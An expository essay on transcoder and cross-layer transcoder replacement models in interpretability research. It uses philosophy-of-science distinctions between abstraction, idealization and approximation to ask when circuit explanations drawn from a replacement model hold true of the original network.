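# Abstraction and Distorting Idealization in Transcoder and Cross-Layer Replacement Models

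## Transcoders and the models built from them

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some of the original parts for trained components that are easier to interpret. Researchers use replacement models in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by examining its internal computations. In language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as Claude, they usually replace the layers known as MLPs with transcoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such models for two of Anthropic's language models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used them to trace how a language model completes an acronym, recalls which sport Michael Jordan plays and adds 36 to 59.

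An explanation obtained this way describes the replacement model, and it describes the original network only to the extent that the two agree. The replacement may omit some of the network's detail, which philosophers of science call abstraction. It may also have properties that the network lacks, which they call idealization. In that case, the explanation can be false of the network. To tell which has happened, we need to know roughly what a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes.

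### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron), and each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ performs two additions for the token at position $t$:

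$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{pre}}$ is the residual stream entering the layer, and $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after attention. The index $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads, and $1\!:\!t$ means the tokens at positions 1 through $t$. Each component only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

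Attention moves information between token positions. Each head computes a query vector and a key vector for every position, takes the dot products of queries with keys, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one for each query. These weights form the attention pattern, which determines how much each position receives from each earlier one. Other matrices in the head determine what information is moved by applying a linear transformation to the residual stream. If the attention pattern is held constant, the rest of the head is therefore linear, so doubling an input doubles its effect and the effects of separate inputs add up.

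The MLP works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the stream at that position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is the activation of one neuron. Suppose that two pieces of information in the stream each raise a neuron's input by 1, and that its offset is −1.5. Either piece alone leaves the input at −0.5 and the neuron off, while the two together bring it to 0.5 and switch it on. Neither piece has a separate effect that one could measure alone and add to the other's.

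The remaining component, normalization, is also nonlinear. Before the residual stream vector enters attention or an MLP, the model divides it by a number that reflects its overall size, called the normalization denominator. If the denominator is the vector's length, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the first entry gives (6, 4), which becomes about (0.83, 0.55), so the second entry's normalized value shrinks even though its original value is still 4. Holding the denominator constant removes this interaction.

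### Why researchers train substitutes for neurons

An MLP is hard to describe in terms of its neurons, the obvious units, because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A diagram showing that this neuron excites another explains very little, because the reader cannot tell which of the four activated it.

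The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many neurons. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even where concepts do not outnumber neurons.

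If concepts lie along directions rather than in single neurons, researchers can try to learn those directions. They train a layer with a very large number of units, called features, and penalize it for using more than a few at once. They hope each feature will then respond to one recognizable thing.

A sparse autoencoder, the older of the two main designs, reconstructs an activation vector as a sum of a few features. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output vector from its input vector, so the transcoder's features describe a step of the computation.

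The difference matters for tracing causes through the network. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that a typical sparse-autoencoder feature is a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To find out how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, a researcher would have to account for all of these neurons, and the result for one input might not hold for another. A transcoder avoids this problem by bypassing the neurons.

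### The per-layer transcoder

Others had suggested transcoders before 2024, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore them in earnest. Their transcoder serves a single MLP and consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $x$ is the MLP's input, and $z(x)$ lists every feature's activation, most of which are zero. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the input direction of feature $i$, which determines how strongly the feature activates. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's output direction, which the transcoder multiplies by the activation and adds to its output. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are offsets. There are usually far more features than entries in $x$.

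Training adjusts these weights to make the following quantity small over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the true MLP output and the prediction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by $\lambda$.

A toy example illustrates both. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and there are three features. The first has input direction (1, 0) and offset −1, so its activation is 1. The second has direction (0, 1) and offset −2, which gives −1, and ReLU turns this into 0. The third has direction (1, −1) and no offset, so its activation is 1. If the first feature's output direction is (0, 3) and the third's is (1, 0), the transcoder predicts (1, 3). If the MLP's actual output is (1.2, 2.9), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The activations sum to 2, so with $\lambda$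 = 0.01 the total loss is 0.07. Some error nearly always remains after training, and a higher $\lambda$ would push training towards fewer or weaker features and a larger error.

This design gives a simple expression for the influence of one feature on another. When feature $i$ in an early layer acts directly on feature $i'$ in a later one at the same token, its contribution is the activation of $i$ times the dot product of $i$'s output direction with the input direction of $i'$. Only the activation depends on the text, since the dot product is fixed after training and one can compute it from the weights without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same idea to a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and ranked all vocabulary tokens by how much their embeddings would activate it. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", from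 which they inferred that the feature fires on Polish and similar surnames.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" reports that transcoders trained on models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters were about as sparse, accurate and readable as sparse autoencoders. In a blind test of 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, 41 transcoder features were judged interpretable, against 38 from the autoencoder. The paper measures accuracy by replacing one MLP with its transcoder, leaving the rest of the network intact, and recording how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

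### The cross-layer transcoder

Language models often reinforce the same piece of information over several layers in a row. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer to represent this, so a researcher has to follow a long chain of near-duplicates. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output through the features was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

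For a network with $L$ layers, the features that read at layer $\ell$ have activations

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big)$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream of the original network at that layer and $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ the encoder matrix. JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets for each feature, and otherwise puts out zero. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ collects contributions from every layer up to that point:

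$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the output directions that features at layer $\ell'$ use to write to layer $\ell$. For example, the prediction at layer 3 is the sum of three terms, one each from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. A feature has one activation but a different output direction for each layer it writes to.

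Training minimizes the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error, added up over all layers, with $y^{\ell}$ as the true MLP output:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$$

The other is the sparsity penalty:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\big(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is that feature's output directions joined into one long vector. The researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. Multiplying by the length of the long vector prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the output directions to match, which wouldn't make anything sparser. The function tanh is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1. Raising its input from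 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles its output, while going from 2 to 4 raises the output only from 0.96 to just under 1. A strongly active feature therefore adds about as much to the penalty as a moderately active one, and the penalty comes close to a count of active features. By contrast, the sum of activations that Dunefsky and colleagues used keeps growing as any activation increases.

Both $x^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$ come from runs of the original network, so during training the CLT never receives a residual stream altered by its own errors.

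Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for each model averaged 88 and 235 active features per token, respectively, with normalized reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%. The extra output directions make CLTs compute-intensive to train. By Barez and colleagues' parameter formula, a CLT for 17 layers has five times as many weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,844 hours on a single H100 chip. They also found that CLTs need fewer features for the same quality, so with equal compute they matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders. Academic groups can train smaller CLTs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library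 that trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

Not everyone accepts that neurons had to be replaced. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed a baseline that kept only the strongly active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reproduced that result on Gemma 3 4B, then applied a small correction to the pruned MLP's output using a single trained linear map. With this correction, the pruned MLP matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs much better. They also examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features were near-copies of individual neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activity.

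Their results still show polysemanticity. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its full range of activations was harder to interpret. Neurons also missed fine-grained concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. A more troubling finding is that a component that does better on the training objective of reproducing the MLP's output can be worse at preserving the model's predictions.

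### The models compared

The underlying model is the trained network that researchers want to explain.

The global replacement model is the original network with every MLP output replaced by its transcoder reconstruction, with no correction for the errors. Ameisen and colleagues call it simply the "replacement model". It runs on any prompt, and their best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases.

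Researchers build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the underlying model's run on that prompt, and add to each MLP reconstruction an error term equal to the true output minus the reconstruction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same construction and says the resulting model behaves identically to the original, "but only on the given input".

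An attribution graph maps the local replacement model's computation on the prompt the model was built for. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs, and its edges are the direct linear effects of one node on another.

A researcher who uses a path in such a graph to explain how the model arrived at its answer is making a claim about the underlying model based on evidence from a replacement. To judge that claim, we need to know what each replacement leaves out and what it gets wrong.

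## Abstraction, idealization and approximation

Leaving something out of a description is different from getting something wrong in it, and a falling ball is enough to show how. Suppose that the ball starts from rest, that gravity accelerates it, and that the air slows it in proportion to its speed. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, writes the equation of motion for a body of unit mass as

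$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g - kv$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time since release, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ the strength of the air resistance. The solution is

$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \frac{gk^2t^3}{6} - \dots$$

If $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared and $k$ is 0.1 per second, the ball is moving at about 9.33 metres per second after one second. Without air it would be moving at 9.8, which is the first term of the series, $gt$.

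A physics teacher might make either of these statements about the ball:

- Gravity has added $gt$ to the ball's speed.
- The ball is falling in a vacuum, so its speed is $gt$.

Both statements use the same formula, which has no term for air resistance. The statement about gravity is true because the teacher reports only gravity's contribution. In the first second, gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed and air resistance subtracts 0.47. The statement about the vacuum is false because there is air around the ball, and its speed after one second is not 9.8 metres per second.

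### Omission and misrepresentation

In the terminology of *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006), the statement about gravity is an abstraction and the statement about the vacuum is an idealization. Abstraction leaves things out while still describing the system truly, whereas idealization treats the system as having features it lacks, usually for simplicity. Abstraction is unavoidable because no description includes everything, but idealization is optional, since a scientist could try to say only what she believes is literally true.

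Martin Jones had already made essentially the same distinction in a 2005 essay, "Idealization and Abstraction: A Framework". Frigg (2022), in *Models and Theories*, credits both philosophers with analysing the distinction in terms of truth. On this analysis, an abstraction is incomplete but not false, whereas an idealization is false if taken literally.

Nancy Cartwright used the same two words in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), but she was mainly interested in causes. For her, scientists idealize when they mentally rearrange an object's inconvenient features. They abstract when they strip away the material and surroundings in which a cause operates, to state what that cause does by itself. The statement about gravity is an abstraction on her account too, since it isolates the contribution of a single cause. Jones and Godfrey-Smith ask more simply whether the finished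 description is true.

A single model can contain both abstractions and idealizations. Godfrey-Smith's example is the simplest textbook model of natural selection, which tracks how common the variants of a single gene are in a population. Describing a population by its gene frequencies alone is an abstraction, because it leaves out almost everything about the organisms. The model also idealizes by assuming an infinitely large population and no mutation. In Godfrey-Smith's view, a description cannot be both abstract and idealized with respect to the same feature, so one has to consider each feature of a model separately. Strictly speaking, a single false assumption makes the whole description false.

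He also describes mistakes that people tend to make with each. A scientist who leaves something out and finds the description useful may conclude that the missing thing does not exist. Someone who has only ever dropped balls from a table could conclude that there is no air resistance, since $gt$ works so well over short falls. People make much the same mistake with idealization when a simple treatment succeeds and they infer that there is nothing more to the system.

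Another mistake is to treat the product of an abstraction as a thing. Godfrey-Smith cites the biologist Richard Lewontin's criticism of heritability statistics. A statistic summarizes how traits vary in a population, and researchers then talk about it as if it were a cause. That causal claim can be wrong even when the summary is accurate.

### Is the difference only a matter of wording?

A critic can object that the teacher left out air resistance both times. *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?* (Nicholaos Jones, 2008) sets out definitions by Steffen Ducheyne that support this objection. (Nicholaos Jones and Martin Jones are different philosophers.) For Ducheyne, we abstract from a property when our model omits it, and we idealize a property when our model omits it and puts a different one in its place. Every idealization is then also an abstraction, a conclusion that Ducheyne accepts, according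 to Frigg. This makes it harder to distinguish "ignoring the air" from "assuming a vacuum".

Godfrey-Smith concedes part of the point, that in mathematics it is often hard to omit something without also imagining it absent. Suppose the teacher writes $v = gt$ for the ball's actual speed $v$ and says she has merely ignored the air. The actual speed depends on every force acting on the ball, so her equation is correct only if the air exerts no force, which makes it an idealization even though she describes it as an omission.

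Building on a remark of Martin Jones's, Frigg replies that an omission counts as an abstraction only when it is wholesale, meaning that the model does not represent that aspect of the target at all. He uses the example of a schoolyard swing. A mechanical model can omit the blue of the seat without misrepresenting the swing, because the model does not represent colours. But it does represent forces, and gravity is the only one it includes, so leaving out friction misrepresents the forces on the swing.

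Frigg's rule explains why the teacher's equation for the actual speed is an idealization. The statement that gravity has added $gt$ is different because it concerns only gravity's contribution, so it would stay true even if the ball were falling through honey. She would be idealizing if she added that gravity is the only force on the ball, because she would then be presenting her list of forces as complete.

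Michael Strevens's 2008 account of abstraction provides a sharper test, which does not depend on how the models are worded. He requires the more detailed model to entail every statement in the more abstract one. Norton's equation entails that gravity adds $gt$ to the speed, because the term $g$ on its right-hand side integrates to $gt$ over $t$ seconds. For any $k$ above zero, however, the equation contradicts the claim that the ball's speed is $gt$.

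The distinction still depends on the theory that the scientist brings to the ball. A scientist using Newtonian mechanics attends to forces and ignores colours. Frigg points out that leaving out buoyancy, the upward push of the air, would not be an idealization under a theory that did not class it as a force. He also leaves open what counts as one "respect" in which a model represents its target, but mentions the option of treating respects as general properties, such as colour, that have specific versions, such as blue. This leaves room for disputed cases, though a dispute about which theory to use is more substantial than one about phrasing.

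Elliott-Graves (2012), in *Abstract and Complete*, attributes some of the trouble to a confusion between two notions of abstraction. On what she calls the material view, the products of abstraction are not concrete. Since real objects, such as balls, are concrete, this view is open to the objection that abstraction always misrepresents and so is no different from idealization. She argues that the omission view withstands this objection better.

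Portides, in *Idealization and abstraction in scientific modeling*, also objects to the omission view, because he thinks subtraction is a poor account of how scientists construct models. He prefers to think of abstraction as extraction, and suggests that abstracting and idealizing are both forms of selective attention. He may be right about how scientists work, but we can still ask whether the finished description is true, and the trustworthiness of an explanation depends on the answer.

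Arnon Levy later refined the distinction by making abstractness comparative. One representation is more abstract than another if it gives less information about the same target. *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (Stuart and Kozlov, 2025) gives the example that "mammal" is more abstract than "red-tailed chipmunk". An abstract description can still be false. "A ball is falling in a vacuum" is more abstract than "a two-kilogram iron ball is falling in a vacuum", but both are false if there is air. A model's sparseness is therefore no evidence that it is true. Causal abstraction is a separate notion, a formal relation between two causal models.

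Levy's other refinement is to separate idealization from error by requiring the mismatch to be deliberate. A physicist who knows about the air and assumes a vacuum is idealizing, while one who has forgotten about the air is mistaken. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, likewise defines idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion, but Martin Jones explicitly denies that intention is needed. Intention bears on whether the scientist was careless, but it does not affect whether her description fits the ball, and a falsehood that nobody chose or noticed can do at least as much damage as a deliberate one.

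### Approximation and substitute systems

Norton uses "idealization" differently. For him, an approximation is an inexact description of the target system, while an idealization is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the target.

"The ball's speed is $gt$" is an approximation, because it is a statement about the real ball and about nothing else. It gets worse as the ball falls:

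| Time (s) | $gt$ (m/s) | Actual speed (m/s) | $gt$ too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9.8 | 9.33 | 5% |
| 10 | 98 | 61.9 | 58% |

Norton sets no general limit on how inexact an approximation may be, because an error of 10% can be acceptable in one setting and far too large in another. The physicist gets an idealization by introducing a second ball, with the same mass and under the same gravity, that falls in a vacuum. The formula $gt$ describes the second ball's speed exactly and the real ball's speed inexactly.

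Norton's distinction therefore cuts across the one between omission and misrepresentation. The unqualified statement that the real ball's speed is $gt$ is false, so Jones and Godfrey-Smith would count it as an idealization, whereas Norton counts it as an approximation. The statement that a ball in a vacuum would reach a speed of $gt$ is true. Norton calls that imagined ball an idealization, but the only false claim would be that the real ball behaves the same way. The statement that gravity has added $gt$ is an exact statement about the target, so it is neither an approximation nor an idealization in Norton's sense.

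The substitute can be real, such as a ball dropped in a vacuum chamber. In Norton's view, it can also be a mathematical object or even a part of the target. Whether it works depends on which of its properties we use. In his example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not if we want to know how it floats. Replacement models are real substitutes, since they are networks that researchers can run and measure.

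Godfrey-Smith also recognizes that one can present the vacuum either as a false description of the real ball or as a true description of an imaginary one. He thinks the differences between approximating, idealizing and modelling are largely practical. Scientists talk of approximation when they stay close to the real system, and of modelling when their immediate concern is the fictional system. Norton thinks the differences are more than practical, because sometimes no substitute system exists.

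### When there is no substitute

Scientists often arrive at a substitute by taking a limit. They consider a series of systems in which some quantity shrinks or grows, and imagine the system at the end of the series. This works for the falling ball. As $k$ goes from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the speed after one second goes from 9.33 to 9.75 to 9.795 metres per second. These speeds approach 9.8, which is the speed of a ball with $k = 0$ after one second, so the limit of the speeds is the speed of the limiting ball.

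Norton's simplest case of failure is a growing sphere. A sphere of radius $r$ has surface area $4\pi r^2$ and volume $4\pi r^3/3$, so the ratio of area to volume is $3/r$. The ratio is 3 for a radius of 1 and 0.03 for a radius of 100, and it approaches zero as the radius grows. No sphere has a ratio of zero, because there is no infinitely large sphere. A sphere is a set of points at the same distance from a centre, and every point in space is a finite distance from any centre. Zero is still a good approximation of the ratio for very large spheres.

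The falling ball provides a similar case if we let the time grow instead of shrinking the air resistance. The ball's speed approaches the terminal speed, $g/k$ or 98 metres per second, which is a good approximation late in the fall. This limiting speed exists even though an infinitely long fall from rest does not, because any fall with a starting moment has lasted only a finite time.

A limit can also fail less obviously. Norton imagines a square divided into smaller and smaller black and white squares, half of them black at each stage. Every point is either black or white at every stage, and while some points settle on one colour, others keep switching forever. The process therefore never produces a grey square, although from a distance the pattern looks more and more like an even grey. He argues that, in the same way, cutting matter into infinitely many, infinitely small pieces does not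 produce the smooth substance that physicists expect when they imagine this process.

In other cases a limiting system exists but has the wrong properties. If we stretch a sphere of radius 1 in one direction, it becomes a long ellipsoid, and its ratio of area to volume approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36. The limiting shape is an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for any very long ellipsoid therefore gives a result about 15% too low.

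Norton concludes that a substitute reached through a limit is dispensable at best. Once the scientist has found the limiting values, she has the approximation she needs, and if she adds a limiting system, she may attribute properties to it that it does not have. Others disagree about particular cases. The physicist Leo Kadanoff held that a phase transition, such as boiling, requires an infinite system, because the mathematical functions for a finite number of particles never jump. Norton replies that a kettle contains finitely many molecules, so its properties cannot jump either. They change so steeply that no observer could tell the change from a jump, and a limiting formula can describe this without an infinite system.

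His argument applies to substitutes that scientists reach by taking a limit of systems they already understand. A substitute built another way, such as a trained network, may well yield information that nobody had before. The risk he identifies remains, though, because a formula that fits some of the target's behaviour does not guarantee that a system exists with all the properties one would like to attribute to it.

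### Why scientists idealize, and how they undo it

A scientist can assume a vacuum for different reasons, and her reason affects whether she should later add air to the model. *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, 2014) distinguishes three types of idealization, each with its own justification.

In Galilean idealization, a scientist simplifies a problem because it is too hard to solve in full. For example, she assumes a vacuum because she cannot yet solve the equation with air resistance, and she plans to add air resistance back when she can. Better mathematics or faster computers should make the idealization unnecessary.

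In minimalist idealization, the scientist keeps only the main causes of a phenomenon because she thinks that this explains it best. Gravity explains why a dropped ball speeds up at all, and a term for air resistance would only distract from that explanation. She may therefore assume a vacuum even if she can easily solve the equation with air resistance. The third type uses several models of one target, each with its own distortions, because no single model serves every purpose.

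A minimalist still has to be right that what she removed makes little difference. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice, 2018) describes, and goes on to criticize, the view that an idealization is harmless if replacing it with a correct assumption would barely change the model's predictions. One can check whether it would by making the replacement, which philosophers call de-idealization.

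Philosophers usually trace the idea of de-idealization to Ernan McMullin's 1985 work on Galilean idealization. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) gives the history of the hydrogen atom as an example. Niels Bohr's 1913 model treated the electron as obeying Newtonian mechanics, although it moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativistic corrections. The new model predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and it reduced to Bohr's for slow electrons. Physicists could now see that Bohr's main results did not depend on ignoring relativity, and also where ignoring it had caused errors.

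This procedure requires the false assumption to correspond to a part of the model that the scientist can change separately. In the falling-ball equation, that part is $k$, which is zero in a vacuum. She also needs independent grounds for thinking that the changed model is more realistic, which she has here because air resists moving bodies. Finally, the results must approach those of the idealized model as she moves the parameter back towards its idealized value. They do so here because every term after $gt$ in the series for $v(t)$ contains $k$ and approaches zero as $k$ does. The first of these terms, $gkt^2/2$, also gives a rough size for the error. After one second it is 0.49, close to the actual difference of 0.47.

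Luo and Chua's standard example from physics has the same structure. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas on the assumption that its particles take up no space and do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

The constant $a$ represents the attraction and $b$ the particles' volume. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal gas law. The extra terms matter little at low pressure and high temperature, so that is when a scientist may use the simpler law. The van der Waals equation is itself idealized, since it treats the particles as featureless hard spheres, but it can still show where the ideal gas law holds.

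Idealizing assumptions cannot be removed one at a time when they are entangled. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, denies that most idealized models divide into accurate and inaccurate parts. He thinks their assumptions interact to misrepresent most of the target's features at once.

A variation on the falling ball shows why interaction is a problem. Suppose a student assumes a vacuum and also uses 9.33 for $g$ instead of 9.8. The two mistakes cancel at one second, and the student gets the right speed. Correcting only $g$ makes the prediction 5% too high, so removing a falsehood has made the model less accurate. A correct output is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions behind it are correct, and changing one assumption while keeping the others can be misleading.

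Sometimes there is no suitable parameter, or the results do not converge. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, which scientists could not relax gradually. Many suspected that the models' singularities, places where the theory breaks down, came from the symmetry and would not occur in nature. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later used different mathematics to prove, without assuming the symmetry, that singularities are a general feature of classical black holes. Luo and Chua count this as de-idealization too, because it compares an idealized model with a more realistic family of models. They think it would count even under a stricter definition, which requires refining a model with another model of the same target.

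Critics object that de-idealization requires too much. On Weisberg's reading of the Galilean approach, the ultimate goal is a complete representation of the target. Luo and Chua agree that physicists never have one, but argue that a partial correction is enough to justify a model within limits. Researchers who replace an MLP with a transcoder are better placed than physicists because they have every weight of the underlying model and can put the original MLP back, so they can compare the transcoder directly with its target.

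### Four questions for any replacement

An explanation can be sound or unsound when the description it is based on is incomplete, false or about another system. To tell which, we need to answer four questions, which apply to a transcoder as much as to a model of a ball in a vacuum.

1. **What does it describe?** The formula $gt$ may give gravity's contribution to the real ball's speed, the real ball's total speed, or the speed of another ball in a vacuum. Until we know which, we cannot tell whether it is true.
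2. **What does it leave out?** The statement that gravity has added $gt$ leaves out the air, and so cannot tell us whether the ball will reach a terminal speed. A pure omission leaves such a question unanswered. It leads to a wrong answer only if someone takes the absence of air from the description as evidence that there is none around the ball.
3. **What is false in it?** If the formula gives the total speed, the false part is the assumption that nothing slows the ball down. It helps to state the false part as exactly as possible, because the next step is to correct it and calculate again.
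4. **Does the falsehood change the answer?** This depends on what we want to know. If we want the speed after one second to within 10%, the vacuum does no harm. If we want the terminal speed, it ruins the answer, since a ball in a vacuum never stops accelerating.

An idealization that changes the answer in this way is a distorting idealization, even if its numerical errors are small. Suppose we drop a second ball of the same size but twice the mass, so that the air has half the effect and $k$ is 0.05. After one second the lighter ball has fallen 4.74 metres and the heavier one 4.82. The vacuum formula gives 4.90 metres for both, which is less than 4% too high in either case. But if we want to know which ball is ahead, the formula wrongly predicts a tie, when the heavier ball is ahead by 8 centimetres.

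## What a replacement model says about the network

A trained transcoder is a set of numbers, and running it is neither true nor false. If a replacement model predicts "football" where the underlying model predicts "basketball", the two have computed different things. But if a researcher concludes from the run that the underlying model would also predict "football", that conclusion is false. We therefore need to know what someone is using a replacement model to claim before we can ask what is false in it.

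### From a working model to a claim

Ecologists know that their simulated forests do not accurately describe any real forest, yet they still test them against data. In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg explains that they are testing a hypothesis about how the model relates to its target. Following Ronald Giere, he gives such hypotheses the form "model M is similar to target T in respects X, Y, and Z". Any two things are similar in some respect, so the hypothesis has no definite content until the scientist names the respects, and which ones matter depends on her purpose.

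The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) describes a related account by Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin, in which a model denotes a target, exemplifies certain properties, and imputes those properties or related ones to the target. To exemplify a property is to have it and refer to it. A paint sample chip exemplifies its colour but not its rectangular shape.

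A replacement model has many properties that researchers don't mean to attribute to the underlying model. It may contain 10 million features with JumpReLU thresholds, but no researcher concludes that the original MLPs do too. Instead, a researcher selects a particular property, such as the order in which certain features activate, and claims that the underlying model has a corresponding one. If it doesn't, the replacement model still represents the underlying model, but inaccurately.

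Training determines which network the transcoder imitates and which quantities it should match. It does not fully settle what the replacement is about, because one researcher may use the replacement only to predict the underlying model's answers, while another uses it to explain them.

### Outputs, layer values and steps

A researcher can use the same replacement to make three claims about the underlying model:

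- It gives these outputs.
- Its layers take these values.
- It reaches them by these steps.

An invented example shows how the claim about steps can be false when the other claims are true. Suppose an underlying model with two MLPs completes the sentence "The currency used in Copenhagen is the". Three entries in its residual stream stand for Copenhagen, Denmark and krone, and we ignore attention and normalization. The first MLP reads the Copenhagen entry and adds the same amount to the Denmark entry. The second MLP reads the Denmark entry and adds twice that amount to the krone entry. If the stream starts at (3, 0, 0), it becomes (3, 3, 0) after the first MLP and (3, 3, 6) after the second.

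Now we replace both MLPs with a CLT in which a single feature is active. It reads the Copenhagen entry at the first layer, so its activation is 3. It writes 3 to Denmark at the first layer and 6 to krone at the second. The stream passes through exactly the same values, but Denmark no longer has any influence on krone. We can see the difference by resetting the Denmark entry to zero between the layers:

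| | Underlying model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the first layer adds to Denmark | 3 | 3 |
| Amount the second layer adds to krone | 6 | 6 |
| Final krone score | 6 | 6 |
| Final krone score after resetting Denmark to 0 | 0 | 6 |

Trying other prompts may not reveal the problem. If a sentence mentions Denmark but not Copenhagen, the stream starts at (0, 3, 0), and the underlying model again gives krone a score of 6. The CLT can match this with another first-layer feature that reads Denmark and writes twice its activation to krone. If the Copenhagen and Denmark entries start at nonnegative values $c$ and $d$, the final krone score is then $2(c + d)$ in both systems, and the layer values also agree.

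A replacement can also get the steps right while getting the values wrong. If it computed krone from Denmark but multiplied by 1.9 instead of 2, the score would be 5.7. Its reconstruction error would be larger than the CLT's, but it would correctly predict that resetting Denmark removes krone. A low reconstruction error is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the steps right.

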